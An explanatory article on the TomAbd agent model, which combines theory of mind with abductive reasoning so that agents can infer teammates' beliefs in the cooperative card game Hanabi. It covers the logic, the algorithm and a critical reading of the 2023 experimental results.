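# Nieves Montes, Nardine Osman and Carles Sierra on theory of mind and abduction in cooperation

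## The problem of acting on what teammates know

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or intends, and to use that representation in reasoning. Between 2022 and 2024, Nieves Montes, Nardine Osman and Carles Sierra, of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, built software agents with a limited form of this ability. Such an agent watches a teammate act, takes the teammate's point of view, and works out which beliefs would explain the action. They tested the agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see every hand except their own.

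*Combining Theory of Mind and Abduction for Cooperation Under Imperfect Information* (Montes, Osman and Sierra, 2022) illustrates most of the problem with one situation from the game. Alice, Bob and Cathy are building a stack of cards in each of five colours, in ascending order, and the red stack stands at 3. On her turn, Alice points to Cathy's rightmost card and tells her that it is her only red card. Cathy concludes that she holds the red 4 and can play it, although nobody mentioned a 4.

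Taken literally, Alice's hint means only that Cathy's rightmost card is red and her other cards are not. The deck has ten red cards, three of which are already on the stack, and two of the other seven are 4s, so the chance that Cathy's card is a 4 is 2 in 7 (ignoring any red cards she can see elsewhere). To be certain, Cathy must also consider the state of the table and assume that Alice would give this hint only if she wanted Cathy to play the card. Montes, Luck and colleagues, in *Combining Theory of Mind and Abductive Reasoning in Agent-Oriented Programming*, call the literal content of the hint explicit information and the rest implicit information. Cathy needs the implicit information to act, and it is only as reliable as her assumption about Alice.

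The assumption can fail. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game of reduced Hanabi, with three colours, three ranks and a single life, that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 lost this way. A yellow 1 was on the table. GPT held a second, useless yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and a playable red 1, about which it had received no hints. Gemini hinted "1", expecting GPT to recognise the red card as a 1 and play it. GPT reasoned that a cooperative partner would not point to cards already played, so it took both of its 1s to be playable and played the older one, which was the yellow. The team lost its only life and scored 0. Many human players follow the convention that GPT relied on, but the two models had never agreed on it.

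Montes did her part of the research as a doctoral student supervised by Sierra and Osman. Montes and colleagues describe their 2022 paper for the European Conference on Multi-Agent Systems (EUMAS) as preliminary work. In it, an agent takes a teammate's perspective only directly. The journal version appeared in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in August 2023, with Michael Luck and Odinaldo Rodrigues as additional authors. Montes did part of the work while visiting their department at King's College London. This version introduced the name TomAbd for the agent model and added the ability to reason through any number of intermediate perspectives. In her thesis, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, dated November 2023, Montes (2023) included the journal paper as the last of three contributions and connected it to the question of how agents could judge rules by other agents' values.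 (The university's repository lists the thesis under Montes Gómez (2024), dated 1 February.) Montes, Luck and colleagues (2024) condensed the journal paper into three pages, under the same title, for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in Auckland.

### Hanabi as a test of cooperation

Two to five players form one team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours (red, green, blue, yellow and white), and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Everyone holds five cards in a game for two or three players, and four cards in a larger game. The team starts with eight information tokens and three lives. On each turn a player does one of the following:

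- Give a hint. The player spends one token and names a colour or a rank to a teammate, pointing out every card in the teammate's hand that matches. Everyone hears it. If Cathy had held two red cards, Alice could not have pointed to just one of them.
- Discard a card. This recovers one token, so it is not allowed while the team still has all eight.
- Play a card. If the card is the next one in its colour, it goes on the stack and the team gains a point. A 5 completes its stack and also returns a token. If the card does not fit, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life.

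After playing or discarding a card, the player draws a replacement. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, which scores the maximum of 25, or loses its third life, which scores 0. Otherwise it ends one round after somebody draws the last card, and the score is the number of cards on the stacks.

Not all researchers give a team zero when it loses all its lives. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, note that much of the earlier research instead counted the cards the team had played before that point. *The Convention Gap* (2026) calls the zero rule strict and the alternative partial, and records both scores for each game between AI players. The scores differ only for teams that lose all their lives, but for a reckless team the difference can be as large as the whole score. Montes and her co-authors give the strict rules.

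Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, proposed Hanabi as a research challenge because it combines features that earlier test games did not. The players have a single common score, so nobody gains by misleading anybody. But the common score also removes a guarantee that players have in chess or two-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy (one that no player can improve on by deviating alone) assures a certain result whatever the opponent does. In Hanabi, how well a strategy works depends on what the teammates are doing. In one equilibrium, nobody tries to communicate through hints and everybody ignores the hints they get. The team plays badly, but no player can do better by changing alone.

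The game also hides information in an unusual way, since everyone else can see the facts a player most needs. Each hint uses a token from a limited stock that the team shares. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the initial tokens, four from completed stacks and 17 from discards. There are 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank. One hint can cover several cards, but there are still too few tokens to give full information about every card. Good teams therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Even beginners seem to do this in their first game, playing cards they have only partly identified because they assume a teammate had a reason for the hint.

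The game is still used as a benchmark. Years ago, specialised agents trained by reinforcement learning scored about 24 out of 25 in two-player self-play, where every member of the team runs the same program, but they do much worse with unfamiliar partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Those models, which include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since had successors, so the gap may well be smaller now.

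### Theory of mind and its orders

Psychologists test for theory of mind in children with a short story. A girl called Sally leaves a ball in a basket and goes outside. While she is away, another girl, Anne, moves it to a box. The children are then asked where Sally will look for the ball. From about the age of four, they answer that she will look in the basket, which requires them to attribute to her a belief they know to be false.

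Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, has a notation for this. $B_i \varphi$ means that agent $i$ believes $\varphi$. A child who passes the test believes that the ball is in the box, $B_{child}(\text{box})$, and also believes that Sally believes it is in the basket, $B_{child} B_{Sally}(\text{basket})$. A statement of the form $B_i B_j \varphi$, "$i$ believes that $j$ believes $\varphi$", is first-order theory of mind. $B_i B_j B_k \varphi$ is second-order, and an $n$-th order statement has $n$ further beliefs nested inside the belief of $i$. The same agent can appear more than once, as in $B_i B_j B_i \varphi$, where $i$ has a belief about what $j$ believes $i$ believes. In the 2022 paper, Montes and colleagues used $K$, for "knows", in place of $B$, because they assumed that whatever an agent perceives about the game is true.

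Cathy's inference about the red 4 is first-order. She cannot see her card, but Alice can, and Cathy can form a belief about what Alice believes about it. Montes and colleagues describe this as using other agents as "sensors".

Hanabi players use second-order reasoning in a move they call a finesse. Suppose the white stack needs a 2 and the red stack is empty. Alice tells Cathy that one of her cards is a 2. Cathy will assume it is the white 2, the only 2 that can be played, but it is the red 2. Bob, whose turn comes between theirs, can see the card and knows that this mistake would lose a life. The only sensible explanation for Alice's hint is that Bob holds the red 1 and Alice expects him to play it first. Bob works this out by thinking about what Alice thinks Cathy will believe, and Alice gets two cards played with one token.

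It is not obvious how deep an agent's reasoning needs to go. In *LLM-Hanabi*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models play five-player Hanabi and state their reasoning at every hint. The player receiving the hint wrote down what the hinter had meant (scored as first-order), and the hinter predicted how the receiver would interpret it (scored as second-order). Another language model graded how well these statements matched. Across models, the first-order score correlated with the game score at 0.76 and the second-order score at 0.58. These correlations do not show that first-order skill causes better play, because stronger models probably do better at everything. Montes and colleagues cite game-theory simulations by de Weerd and co-workers in which first- and second-order reasoning gave a clear advantage over less sophisticated opponents, but deeper reasoning was not worth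 the added complexity. Those games were competitive, so it is unclear how far the result applies to teams.

Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about how people work out what others believe and will do next. According to theory-theory, people apply an implicit set of general rules about minds, called folk psychology. According to simulation theory, people don't use such rules. They imagine being in the other person's position and apply their own ordinary reasoning from there.

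Montes and colleagues lean towards simulation because they see a clearer way to turn it into a working program. An agent that can already reason from its own beliefs needs only a different set of beliefs to reason from. Montes also cites a 2009 comparison by Harbers and colleagues, who built both kinds of agent for virtual training systems and found the simulating one lighter and its code easier to reuse. But simulation works only if the other agent reasons much as you do, which the 2022 model guarantees by having the whole team follow one known strategy. The Barcelona agents are not pure simulators, because they rely on explicit rules about what each player can see, which amount to a small theory of other minds. Montes and colleagues claim only that their agents are closer to simulation than to the alternative.

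### Abduction

Once Cathy has taken Alice's perspective, she still has to work out why Alice gave the hint by reasoning backwards from that action to the beliefs behind it.

Deduction derives $\psi$ from $\varphi$ and the rule $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$. Abduction starts from the same rule and an observation of $\psi$, and proposes $\varphi$ as a possible explanation. This explanation may be wrong, since something else could have produced $\psi$. Unlike induction, which draws a general principle from many observations, abduction gives an explanation that consists of facts about the case at hand.

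Abductive logic programming turns this into something a computer can carry out. A theory has three parts, $\langle T, A, IC \rangle$:

- $T$ is a logic program, a set of facts and if-then rules about the domain.
- $A$ is a set of abducibles, the facts that the reasoner does not know but may assume. No abducible may be the conclusion of a rule in $T$.
- $IC$ is a set of integrity constraints, conditions that nothing may violate.

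An explanation of an observation $Q$ is a set of abducibles $\Delta \subseteq A$ such that $Q$ follows from the program plus these assumptions, written $T \cup \Delta \models Q$, and $T \cup \Delta$ respects the constraints.

For a household example, suppose that a lamp will not light while the fridge is humming in the next room. The program $T$ is:

```
lamp_dark :- bulb_dead.
lamp_dark :- power_cut.
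fridge_humming.
```

The first line reads "the lamp is dark if the bulb is dead". The abducibles are `bulb_dead` and `power_cut`, and the one constraint is that `power_cut` and `fridge_humming` never hold together. The observation is `lamp_dark`. Of the four candidate sets, the empty set doesn't explain the observation. The two sets containing `power_cut` do, but they violate the constraint because the fridge is humming. Only {`bulb_dead`} is left. If the fridge were not humming, all three non-empty sets would pass, and we would need a further criterion to choose the best. The program can't produce the explanation that the lamp is unplugged, because it has no rule about plugs.

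"Respects the constraints" can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, the program and the explanation together must prove every constraint. On the weaker reading, they only have to avoid contradicting any. Montes and colleagues adopt the weaker reading because it lets an agent work with partial explanations. Suppose a constraint requires every card to have some colour and some rank. An explanation that gives only a card's rank contradicts nothing and may be exactly what a player needs, but it would be rejected under the strict reading because it leaves the colour open and so doesn't prove the constraint.

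In Cathy's case, the observation $Q$ is that Alice hinted red, and the abducibles include the possible ranks of the card that Cathy cannot see. Alice is the actor, whose action needs explaining, and Cathy is the observer. Cathy uses theory of mind to build the program $T$ from her estimate of Alice's beliefs, in place of her own, and the rules she thinks Alice plays by. If she is wrong about those rules, the explanation can pass every check and still lead the team to lose a life.

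## How an agent infers beliefs from an action

In the Barcelona model, Cathy searches for a proof to work out that she holds the red 4. She replaces her own beliefs with an estimate of Alice's, tries to prove that Alice would give this hint, and keeps track of the facts she has to assume for the proof. The steps below follow TomAbd, the 2023 version of the model, except where the text mentions the 2022 version.

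### Taking Alice's viewpoint

Cathy's belief base is a logic program, $T_{Cathy}$. It contains the facts she perceives, such as the heights of the stacks and the cards in Alice's and Bob's hands, along with rules about the game and the team's strategy. She first copies all of this to a backup. Then she works out what Alice believes and puts that in place of her own beliefs. For any observer $i$ and actor $j$, Montes and colleagues define the new program as

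$$T_{i,j} = \{\varphi \mid T_i \models \text{believes}(j, \varphi)\}$$

This is the set of every $\varphi$ for which $i$'s program can prove that $j$ believes $\varphi$.

The programmer has to write the rules for what other agents believe. For the colours of cards in Hanabi, the rule amounts to this:

```
believes(Viewer, has_card_colour(Holder, S, C)) :-
    has_card_colour(Holder, S, C), Viewer \== Holder.
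```

If Cathy believes that a player has a card of colour C in slot S, she assumes that everyone except the holder believes it too. When she applies this rule to Alice, the program keeps Bob's cards, which both of them can see, and leaves out Alice's own, which Alice can't see. It also leaves out Cathy's cards. Alice can see them, but Cathy has no beliefs about them to attribute to Alice, so her estimate of Alice's beliefs lacks the information she needs most.

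The rules of the game and the strategy have to carry over too, because Cathy needs them to prove Alice's action. Montes and colleagues make this explicit in their 2022 paper, where the observer keeps all her rules when she switches perspective, except those she inferred from earlier actions, which other agents may not share.

### Finding explanations

Cathy now tries to prove that Alice would hint red. Montes and colleagues print their rule for playing a card but not their rules for hints, so the first rule here is a simplified invention in the same style:

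```
action(Giver, hint(Receiver, C)) :-
    player_turn(Giver), has_card_colour(Receiver, S, C),
    has_card_rank(Receiver, S, R), playable(C, R).

playable(C, R) :- stack(C, Size), R = Size + 1.
```

Under this rule, a player hints a colour when the receiver has a playable card of that colour. In this example, Cathy has already recorded the literal content of the hint, so she knows that her only red card is in slot 5, her rightmost.

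The search checks the conditions in order. It is Alice's turn, and the card in slot 5 is red. The next condition requires the card's rank, which the program can't supply. In an ordinary logic program, the rule would fail here. Cathy's program first checks whether the missing fact is an abducible, meaning one that she may assume. A rank is abducible if she has no belief about what the card's rank is and doesn't explicitly believe that this particular rank is wrong. All five ranks qualify, so the search tries each one. The red stack is at 3, so only a 4 satisfies the last condition, which leaves one explanation, {`has_card_rank(cathy,5,4)`}.

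The search continues after it finds one explanation. If the team's strategy gave Alice another reason to hint red, such as keeping Cathy from discarding a valuable card, the search would return a second explanation.

### Discarding explanations that fail

Cathy checks her explanations twice, once from Alice's viewpoint and once after restoring her own beliefs from the backup. In each check, she removes any fact the current program can already prove. Then she rejects the explanation if adding it would trigger an impossibility clause, such as the rule that a card can't have two colours. The rank 4 is new to Cathy and contradicts nothing, so she keeps it.

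The two checks can give different results. Suppose Alice plays a card from her own hand, and the search finds two explanations, one with a blue card and one with a white card. Both are possible from Alice's viewpoint, but Cathy can see that the card is white. The white explanation adds nothing to Cathy's beliefs, and the blue one would give the card two colours. She learns nothing about the card, but she can still record that, as far as Alice knew, it was blue or white.

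In the 2022 version, the agent drops any explanation that is empty once known facts are removed. Taken literally, this is a mistake. An empty explanation means that what Cathy already knows accounts for the action, so she has no reason to believe any of the alternatives. If she drops it and keeps the alternatives, she will conclude that one of them must be true. The pseudocode in the journal version keeps the empty explanation, which avoids the problem.

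### Storing and deleting explanations

If several explanations survive, Cathy concludes that at least one of them is true. In logical notation, she joins the facts within each explanation with "and", and the explanations with "or":

$$(\varphi_{11} \wedge \ldots \wedge \varphi_{1n_1}) \vee \ldots \vee (\varphi_{m1} \wedge \ldots \wedge \varphi_{mn_m})$$

A program made of facts and if-then rules has no direct way to state that a card is blue or white. It can, however, state that a combination of facts is impossible. Cathy therefore takes the negation of the whole formula and stores it as a new impossibility clause. With only one explanation, the clause is short:

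```
imp [source(abduction)] :- ~has_card_rank(cathy,5,4).
```

The symbol `~` means that something is false, so the clause makes it impossible for the card in slot 5 not to be a 4. The label in brackets marks the clause as something Cathy inferred, not a rule of the game. She puts what she infers from Alice's viewpoint inside a `believes(alice, ...)` statement and uses it again the next time she takes that viewpoint.

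Neither version of the model ranks explanations by probability, so a far-fetched explanation that passes the checks is treated the same as an obvious one. Some other abductive systems choose the most probable explanation. Montes and colleagues left weighting explanations for later work, but the 2023 version lets a developer add it.

Whenever Cathy perceives something new, she deletes any stored explanations that her other beliefs now prove. Once she plays the card and sees that it is the red 4, she no longer needs the clause. The journal paper's text also mentions dropping explanations that are no longer correct, but its pseudocode tests only whether they have become redundant. If the card turned out to be a red 5, a developer would need to add a test to remove the false clause.

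### Acting when every possibility agrees

The stored clauses affect what Cathy does on her own turn. By default, a TomAbd agent goes through the strategy's rules from the highest priority to the lowest. For each rule, it lists the ways the facts it doesn't know could turn out, leaving out any that trigger an impossibility clause. It then works out which action the strategy gives in each remaining case. If the action is always the same, the agent takes it. Otherwise it moves on to the next rule. If no rule leads to a single action, the agent needs a default action specified by the developer.

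Given only the literal hint, Cathy's red card could have any of the five ranks. Only a 4 is playable, so she wouldn't play the card. The stored clause rules out the other four ranks, so she plays it.

An agent can also act without knowing exactly what it holds. In an example by Montes and colleagues, Alice has learned from a hint that her cards in slots 2 and 4 are 3s and that her other cards are not. From an earlier move by a teammate, she has inferred that the card in slot 2 is blue or white:

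```
imp [source(abduction)] :-
    ~has_card_colour(alice,2,blue),
    ~has_card_colour(alice,2,white).
```

The clause excludes green, yellow and red for slot 2, leaving blue and white. The blue and white stacks both stand at 2, so a 3 of either colour is playable. The strategy recommends playing slot 2 in both cases, and Alice plays it without knowing its colour. She can't do the same with slot 4, which is also a 3, because it could be red and the red stack already has its 3.

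To make this decision, Alice needs to consider only the colour of one card, which is much faster than listing every possible arrangement of her hand.

The method is very cautious. If playing a card makes sense in 19 of 20 possibilities, the agent won't play it on that basis, even when the team has lives to spare and the exception is unlikely. A good human player would often take that risk. The caution protects the team only from uncertainty the agent has represented. If a stored explanation is false, the wrong action can seem right in all the remaining possibilities.

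### When a teammate follows another strategy

Montes and colleagues restrict their 2022 model to what they call common expertise domains, which meet three conditions:

- All agents share a complete ontology. They know every feature that describes a state of the game and every value it can take, so each of them can work out which states fit what they see. Cathy doesn't know her card's rank, but she knows that the ranks run from 1 to 5.
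- All agents know the team's strategy, which specifies what each of them should do in any state, and they all follow it. The model doesn't cover how the team came to agree on it.
- Perception is faultless. Whatever an agent perceives is true, and every agent correctly observes what the others do.

Under these conditions, the observer can adopt anything that she concludes the actor knows. The paper states this as an axiom:

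$$K_i K_j \varphi \rightarrow K_i \varphi$$

If Cathy knows that Alice knows the card is a 4, then Cathy knows it is a 4. This rule is reasonable for knowledge, since nobody can know something false, but it would be a bad rule for beliefs. In the Sally story, a child who adopted Sally's beliefs would conclude that the ball is still in the basket. The 2022 agents couldn't represent Sally's mistake, because they could attribute to others only knowledge they also had.

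The condition about strategy is probably the hardest to meet outside a team of identical programs. Suppose Cathy's rightmost card is the red 5, and she is likely to discard it next. The deck has only one red 5, so Alice hints red to protect it. In the H-group, an online community whose beginner conventions inspired the agents' strategy, players save a 5 by naming its number instead, according to the group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*. If Cathy's program follows that convention, a red hint can't be an attempt to save a 5, and the search again returns only the red 4. Nothing Cathy can see contradicts that result. She plays the card, which doesn't fit because the red stack has only reached 3, and the team loses a life. The red 5 goes to the discard pile, so the team can now score at most 24.

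Montes and her co-authors recognise that a teammate with another strategy could harm the team in this way. Among other things, they suggest that the observer accept an explanation only if her trust in the actor exceeds a threshold. In the 2022 paper this is a possible extension. In 2023, the function that finds explanations returns them without storing them, so a developer can add such a test. The Hanabi agents have no such test and store every explanation immediately.

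A threshold would deal with only part of the problem. In the red 5 example, Alice had a good reason for her hint and Cathy misread it, so the mistake doesn't make Alice unreliable. A strict threshold would prevent the mistake, but Cathy would also lose whatever she could have learned from Alice's other hints.

Cathy would do better with the right rules for Alice. The 2023 model allows this because its action selection clauses represent what the observer believes about each agent's strategy, and they can differ between teammates. Montes and colleagues note that the actor doesn't even have to be a TomAbd agent. If Cathy's rules for Alice included saving 5s by colour, the search would return two explanations, a red 4 and a red 5. Only the 4 is playable, so Cathy would keep the card. But someone has to write those rules, because the model can't learn them.

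In *Engineering Socially-Oriented Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*, a 2022 summary of her doctoral research, Montes planned to extend the model to ad hoc teamwork, in which agents have to coordinate without an agreed strategy. She described this as the most far-reaching of her three options for further work. The EUMAS paper suggests borrowing methods for recognising other agents' goals and intentions, but doesn't work out how. In *Towards Convention-Based Game Strategies*, Pan and Sierra instead add a language-processing component to the action selection of an existing agent model, which lets agents adopt conventions as they go and so become more predictable to each other. This could help a team arrive at a shared strategy, but it doesn't obviously help an agent whose teammate keeps to a different one.

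### What changed in 2023

The journal version replaced knowledge with belief, so an agent can now attribute to a teammate a belief that the agent itself rejects. Cathy does this when she records that, for all Alice knew, the white card could have been blue. In the Hanabi tests, the agents still adopt whatever passes their own checks, so in practice they trust each other much as before.

The new version also lets an agent reason through several teammates in turn. A viewpoint is a list of agents, such as [Alice, Cathy], and the observer applies the switch once for each name:

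$$T_{i,j,\ldots,k,l} = \{\varphi \mid T_{i,j,\ldots,k} \models \text{believes}(l, \varphi)\}$$

The list can't begin with the observer or name the same agent twice in a row. The 2022 paper already contained a similar formula but covered only first-order reasoning. Going deeper would have meant assuming that teammates' rules about what others know are the same as the observer's.

A player needs deeper viewpoints for a finesse, in which Bob has to work out what Alice expects Cathy to make of a hint. Bob takes the viewpoint [Alice, Cathy] and explains Alice's action from there. He starts out seeing Alice's and Cathy's hands, but the visibility rule removes Alice's cards when he switches to Alice's viewpoint, and Cathy's cards when he switches from there to Cathy's. He is left with the public facts and no cards that he has seen directly, so he has to fill many more gaps with assumptions. Montes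 and colleagues list this growing uncertainty as a topic for future research.

A TomAbd agent computes each viewpoint when it needs it and discards it afterwards. Earlier agents with theory of mind usually kept a separate, permanent belief base for each peer. To reason at greater depth, such an agent would have to store and update another belief base for every possible chain of agents. In a five-player game there are 4 chains of length one, 16 of length two and 64 of length three. Computing viewpoints on demand saves that memory, but the agent has to repeat the computation each time.

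*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent of the earlier design. The agent starts with a set of beliefs about what another agent believes. Before it answers a question, it adds each possible answer to that set and simulates what the listener would conclude. The listener accepts an answer only if its trust in the speaker exceeds a threshold, 0.25 for a credulous agent and 0.75 for a sceptical one. The paper gives no method for calculating trust, and TomAbd would need one too if it used thresholds. The 2019 agent predicts the effects of its own words to choose what to say, while a TomAbd agent reasons backwards from another agent's action to learn about the world.

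Work by Sindlar and co-workers is closer in purpose, because they infer an agent's beliefs and goals from a series of its actions. Montes and colleagues point out that this work covers only first-order reasoning and gives no details of how the observer would use the explanations afterwards.

TomAbd is available as a library for Jason, a programming language for agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A developer writes the rules for each domain and can replace the default methods for revising explanations, updating them and selecting actions, but cannot change the viewpoint switch or the search for explanations. The developer also decides when an agent should look for an explanation, according to AI4Europe's *TomAbd* page. In Hanabi, the players announce each move to the team before making it, and the announcement triggers the search.

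## What the Hanabi experiments show

In 2022, Montes and colleagues first tested their agents in 500 games for each team size from two to five players. The paper presents the results only as box plots. At every team size, more than half of the games yielded over half a point per hint. Montes and colleagues chose half a point as the benchmark because a player needs two hints, one for colour and one for rank, to identify a card completely. The benchmark is loose, since one hint can cover several cards. The agents could play the game, but all of them inferred beliefs from their teammates' actions. Without a comparison team, the test couldn't separate the effect of these inferences from that of the team's strategy.

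In the 2023 experiment, Montes and colleagues again used teams of identical agents, but this time they ran every game twice, once with the search for explanations switched on and once with it off. Random seeds 0 to 499 fixed the order of the deck, so both versions of a game used the same cards. Across four team sizes, they ran 4,000 games in total. The agents followed the simple strategy based on the H-group's beginner conventions and used only first-order reasoning.

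### Scores and hints

| Players | Mean score, inference off | Mean score, inference on | Points per hint, off | Points per hint, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.57 (SD 2.93) | 18.61 (SD 5.92) | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 12.52 (SD 1.56) | 17.97 (SD 1.94) | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11.23 (SD 1.36) | 16.50 (SD 1.61) | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 9.23 (SD 1.30) | 14.42 (SD 1.37) | 0.33 | 0.62 |

Inference raised the average score at every team size. Montes and colleagues point out that the percentage improvement grows with team size, from 27% for two players to 59% for five. Much of that growth occurs because larger teams score lower without inference. In points, the gain is 4.0 for two players and between 5.2 and 5.5 for larger teams.

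The teams with inference also scored more points per hint. Dividing the average five-player score by the average points per hint suggests that they reached their higher scores with fewer hints, roughly 23 per game compared with 28 for the teams without inference.

Each inference took a few hundred milliseconds. The time increased with team size because the agents had more facts to search through, from 10 about other players' cards in a two-player game to 32 in a five-player game. Checking whether stored explanations were still needed took about a hundredth as long, partly because no agent ever held more than three. These times apply only to first-order reasoning.

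Montes and colleagues used paired t-tests to confirm that scores were better with inference. They also report that the scores were normally distributed, but this is hard to reconcile with the two-player results. A normal distribution with a mean of 18.61 and a standard deviation of 5.92 would put about one game in seven above 25, the maximum score. A cluster of zeros would explain the spread better, since a team that loses its third life scores 0. If this happened in about 8% of the games, and the other games averaged 20.3 with a standard deviation of 2, the overall figures would match the reported ones. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how many games ended this way. If it's right, two-player teams with inference usually scored above their average but occasionally scored 0.

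The main result doesn't depend on the data being normally distributed, because a t-test works well on skewed data with 500 pairs of games. Even if scores from games with the same deck were uncorrelated, the two-player gain would be more than ten times its standard error.

### Measuring what the agents inferred

Montes and colleagues also measured how much the agents learned about their own cards. At each point in the game, a player can calculate the probability of every possible identity for a card, using the hints, the visible cards and any stored explanations. The distance between the player's beliefs and the truth is then

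$$-\log_{25} P(\text{true card})$$

A card has 25 possible identities. The distance is 1 for a player who considers them all equally likely and 0 for a player who knows the card.

Suppose Alice holds the blue 3 and starts with all 25 identities equally likely. (In a real game they wouldn't be, because the deck has more 1s than 5s.) She learns from a hint that the card is a 3, which leaves five colours. The probability of the true card is now 1/5 and the distance is 0.5. From a teammate's move, she then infers that the card is blue or white. The probability rises to 1/2 and the distance falls to 0.215, so the inference removes 57% of the distance left after the hint.

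The average reduction in the experiment was between 85% and 91%, presumably counting only the cards that an explanation was about. If players had come that close to knowing their whole hands on every turn, they would surely have scored more. The measure also fails when an explanation wrongly excludes the true card, because that card then has a probability of 0 and the distance becomes infinite. Either this never happened or the averages leave those cases out, and the paper doesn't specify which.

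A second calculation compares the information that players inferred with the information they got simply by watching the game, including the literal content of hints. Montes and colleagues measure each change in a player's beliefs, from distribution $Q$ to distribution $P$, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_{25} \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In Alice's case, the hint provides 0.5 units of explicit information, and the inference adds 0.285 units of implicit information, or 36% of the total. When Montes and colleagues added up the information across all cards and moves in the actual games, implicit information made up 15% to 19% of the total.

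They then estimated how many points this information was worth. Suppose a team without inference scores 12 points from 20 units of explicit information, or 0.6 points per unit. With the same deck, a team with inference gains 20 explicit and 4 implicit units and scores 18. At 0.6 points per unit, the explicit information accounts for 12 of those points. They would attribute the other 6, a third of the score, to the implicit information, which is a sixth of the total information.

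| Players | Reduction in distance | Implicit share of information | Share of score credited to it | Gain in mean score as a share of score with inference (calculated from the first table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15% | 28% | 22% |
| 3 | 88% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| 4 | 89% | 19% | 32% | 32% |
| 5 | 91% | 19% | 38% | 36% |

Montes and colleagues conclude that implicit information contributes 1.7 to 2 times its share. This relies on the doubtful assumption that a unit of explicit information is worth the same number of points in both versions of a game. If the blue and white stacks both stand at 2, Alice can play her blue 3, but she needs both the hint and the inference to know that she can. The method attributes everything they achieve together to the inference.

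Judging by the last column of the table, the calculation seems to add little to the plain scores. If a team gathers about as much explicit information with inference as without it, the credited points are the difference between the two scores. For three or more players, the credited share is within about two percentage points of that difference.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Switching off the inference may handicap the comparison team, because its players still use a strategy designed for teammates who interpret hints. For example, Alice hints red so that Cathy will play her red 4. If Cathy takes the hint literally, she has to wait for someone to tell her the card's rank, and Alice has no particular reason to do so. A team designed for literal players would choose its hints differently. The comparison teams averaged less than half a point per hint, which fits this explanation, but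 Montes and colleagues didn't test it.

Players who read hints literally can score much higher than 14.57. The first agent in the series produced by off-belief learning, a training method from 2021, takes past actions almost entirely at face value. In 1,000 two-player games reported in *The Convention Gap*, this agent made 22,791 plays, of which 6.3% failed. That is about 21 successful plays per game, each worth a point if the team keeps its points after losing its last life. Training gave this agent a better overall strategy than a few beginners' rules, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the handicap of reading hints literally. But the four-point gain in the two-player experiment can't be taken as the general value of interpreting hints.

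The experiment also can't show that the agents needed theory of mind. *The Convention Gap* calculates how often plays would fail if hints conveyed only their literal content, and compares this with how often they actually fail. In one set of simulations, a simple agent that played the hinted card without considering anyone's beliefs failed up to 15.5 percentage points less often than predicted, because its partner tended to hint playable cards. Testing a third version of the Barcelona team, with a fixed rule of this kind in place of the search, would show how much the search contributes. The search does have the advantage that if a developer changes the team's strategy, the agents can interpret actions under the new one without separate rules for doing so.

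Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, ran a more detailed test on agents trained by off-belief learning. They blocked the plays an agent made in one type of situation and compared the drop in score with the drop from blocking equally many plays at random. Blocking a single type lowered the score only slightly more, partly because the agents made some of the same plays later in other situations. Blocking several types together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the separate losses added up to 0.77. The Barcelona experiment switches off every inference at once, so it can't show which ones matter or whether some could replace others.

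### Deeper reasoning

The model can reason through several viewpoints, but the experiment didn't use this ability. The strategy also left out finesses, in which a player has to act on a hint given to someone else. Montes and colleagues expect that such conventions would improve the scores.

Perrotin (2025), in *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi*, shows that a logic with at most two layers of statements about who knows what can describe how knowledge develops during a game, although a single layer can express common knowledge within a group (everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). In her model, a hint tells players only which cards have a certain colour or rank. The model doesn't cover the reasons for giving the hint, which a TomAbd agent tries to infer, so her result doesn't settle how deep that reasoning has to go.

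Data on human players suggest that the omitted conventions are valuable but rare. Fukushima and Puphal studied two-player games from the website where the H-group community plays. About 4% of the plays came immediately after a hint that pointed to a different card. When the hint named a colour, these plays failed 61 percentage points less often than would be expected from the literal information. When it named a rank, they failed 41 points less often. For the most advanced trained agents, the figures were 14 and 10 points. They found that a difference in depth of reasoning doesn't by itself explain this gap, so giving TomAbd agents more viewpoints might not be enough. The trained agents still scored higher overall, averaging 24.16 compared with 18.52 for the human pairs.

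### Trained agents and human partners

The Barcelona agents were not among the strongest Hanabi players, but Montes and colleagues weren't looking for the best strategy. They describe their agents' scores as in line with those of other rule-based agents, and compare them with an average of 24.6 for a system that Lerer and colleagues published in 2020. A later agent, R3D2, scored at least 20 in teams of two to four and about 18 in teams of five, according to Ramesh and colleagues.

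High scores with identical teammates don't necessarily make an agent a good partner for people. In a 2021 study by Siu and co-workers, people preferred rule-based agents to trained ones, even though their scores were similar. Montes and colleagues report that participants found the trained agents less reliable and harder to understand. This is a point in favour of rule-based agents in general, but nobody in these experiments played with a TomAbd agent. Montes and colleagues propose a study of people playing with TomAbd agents as future work.

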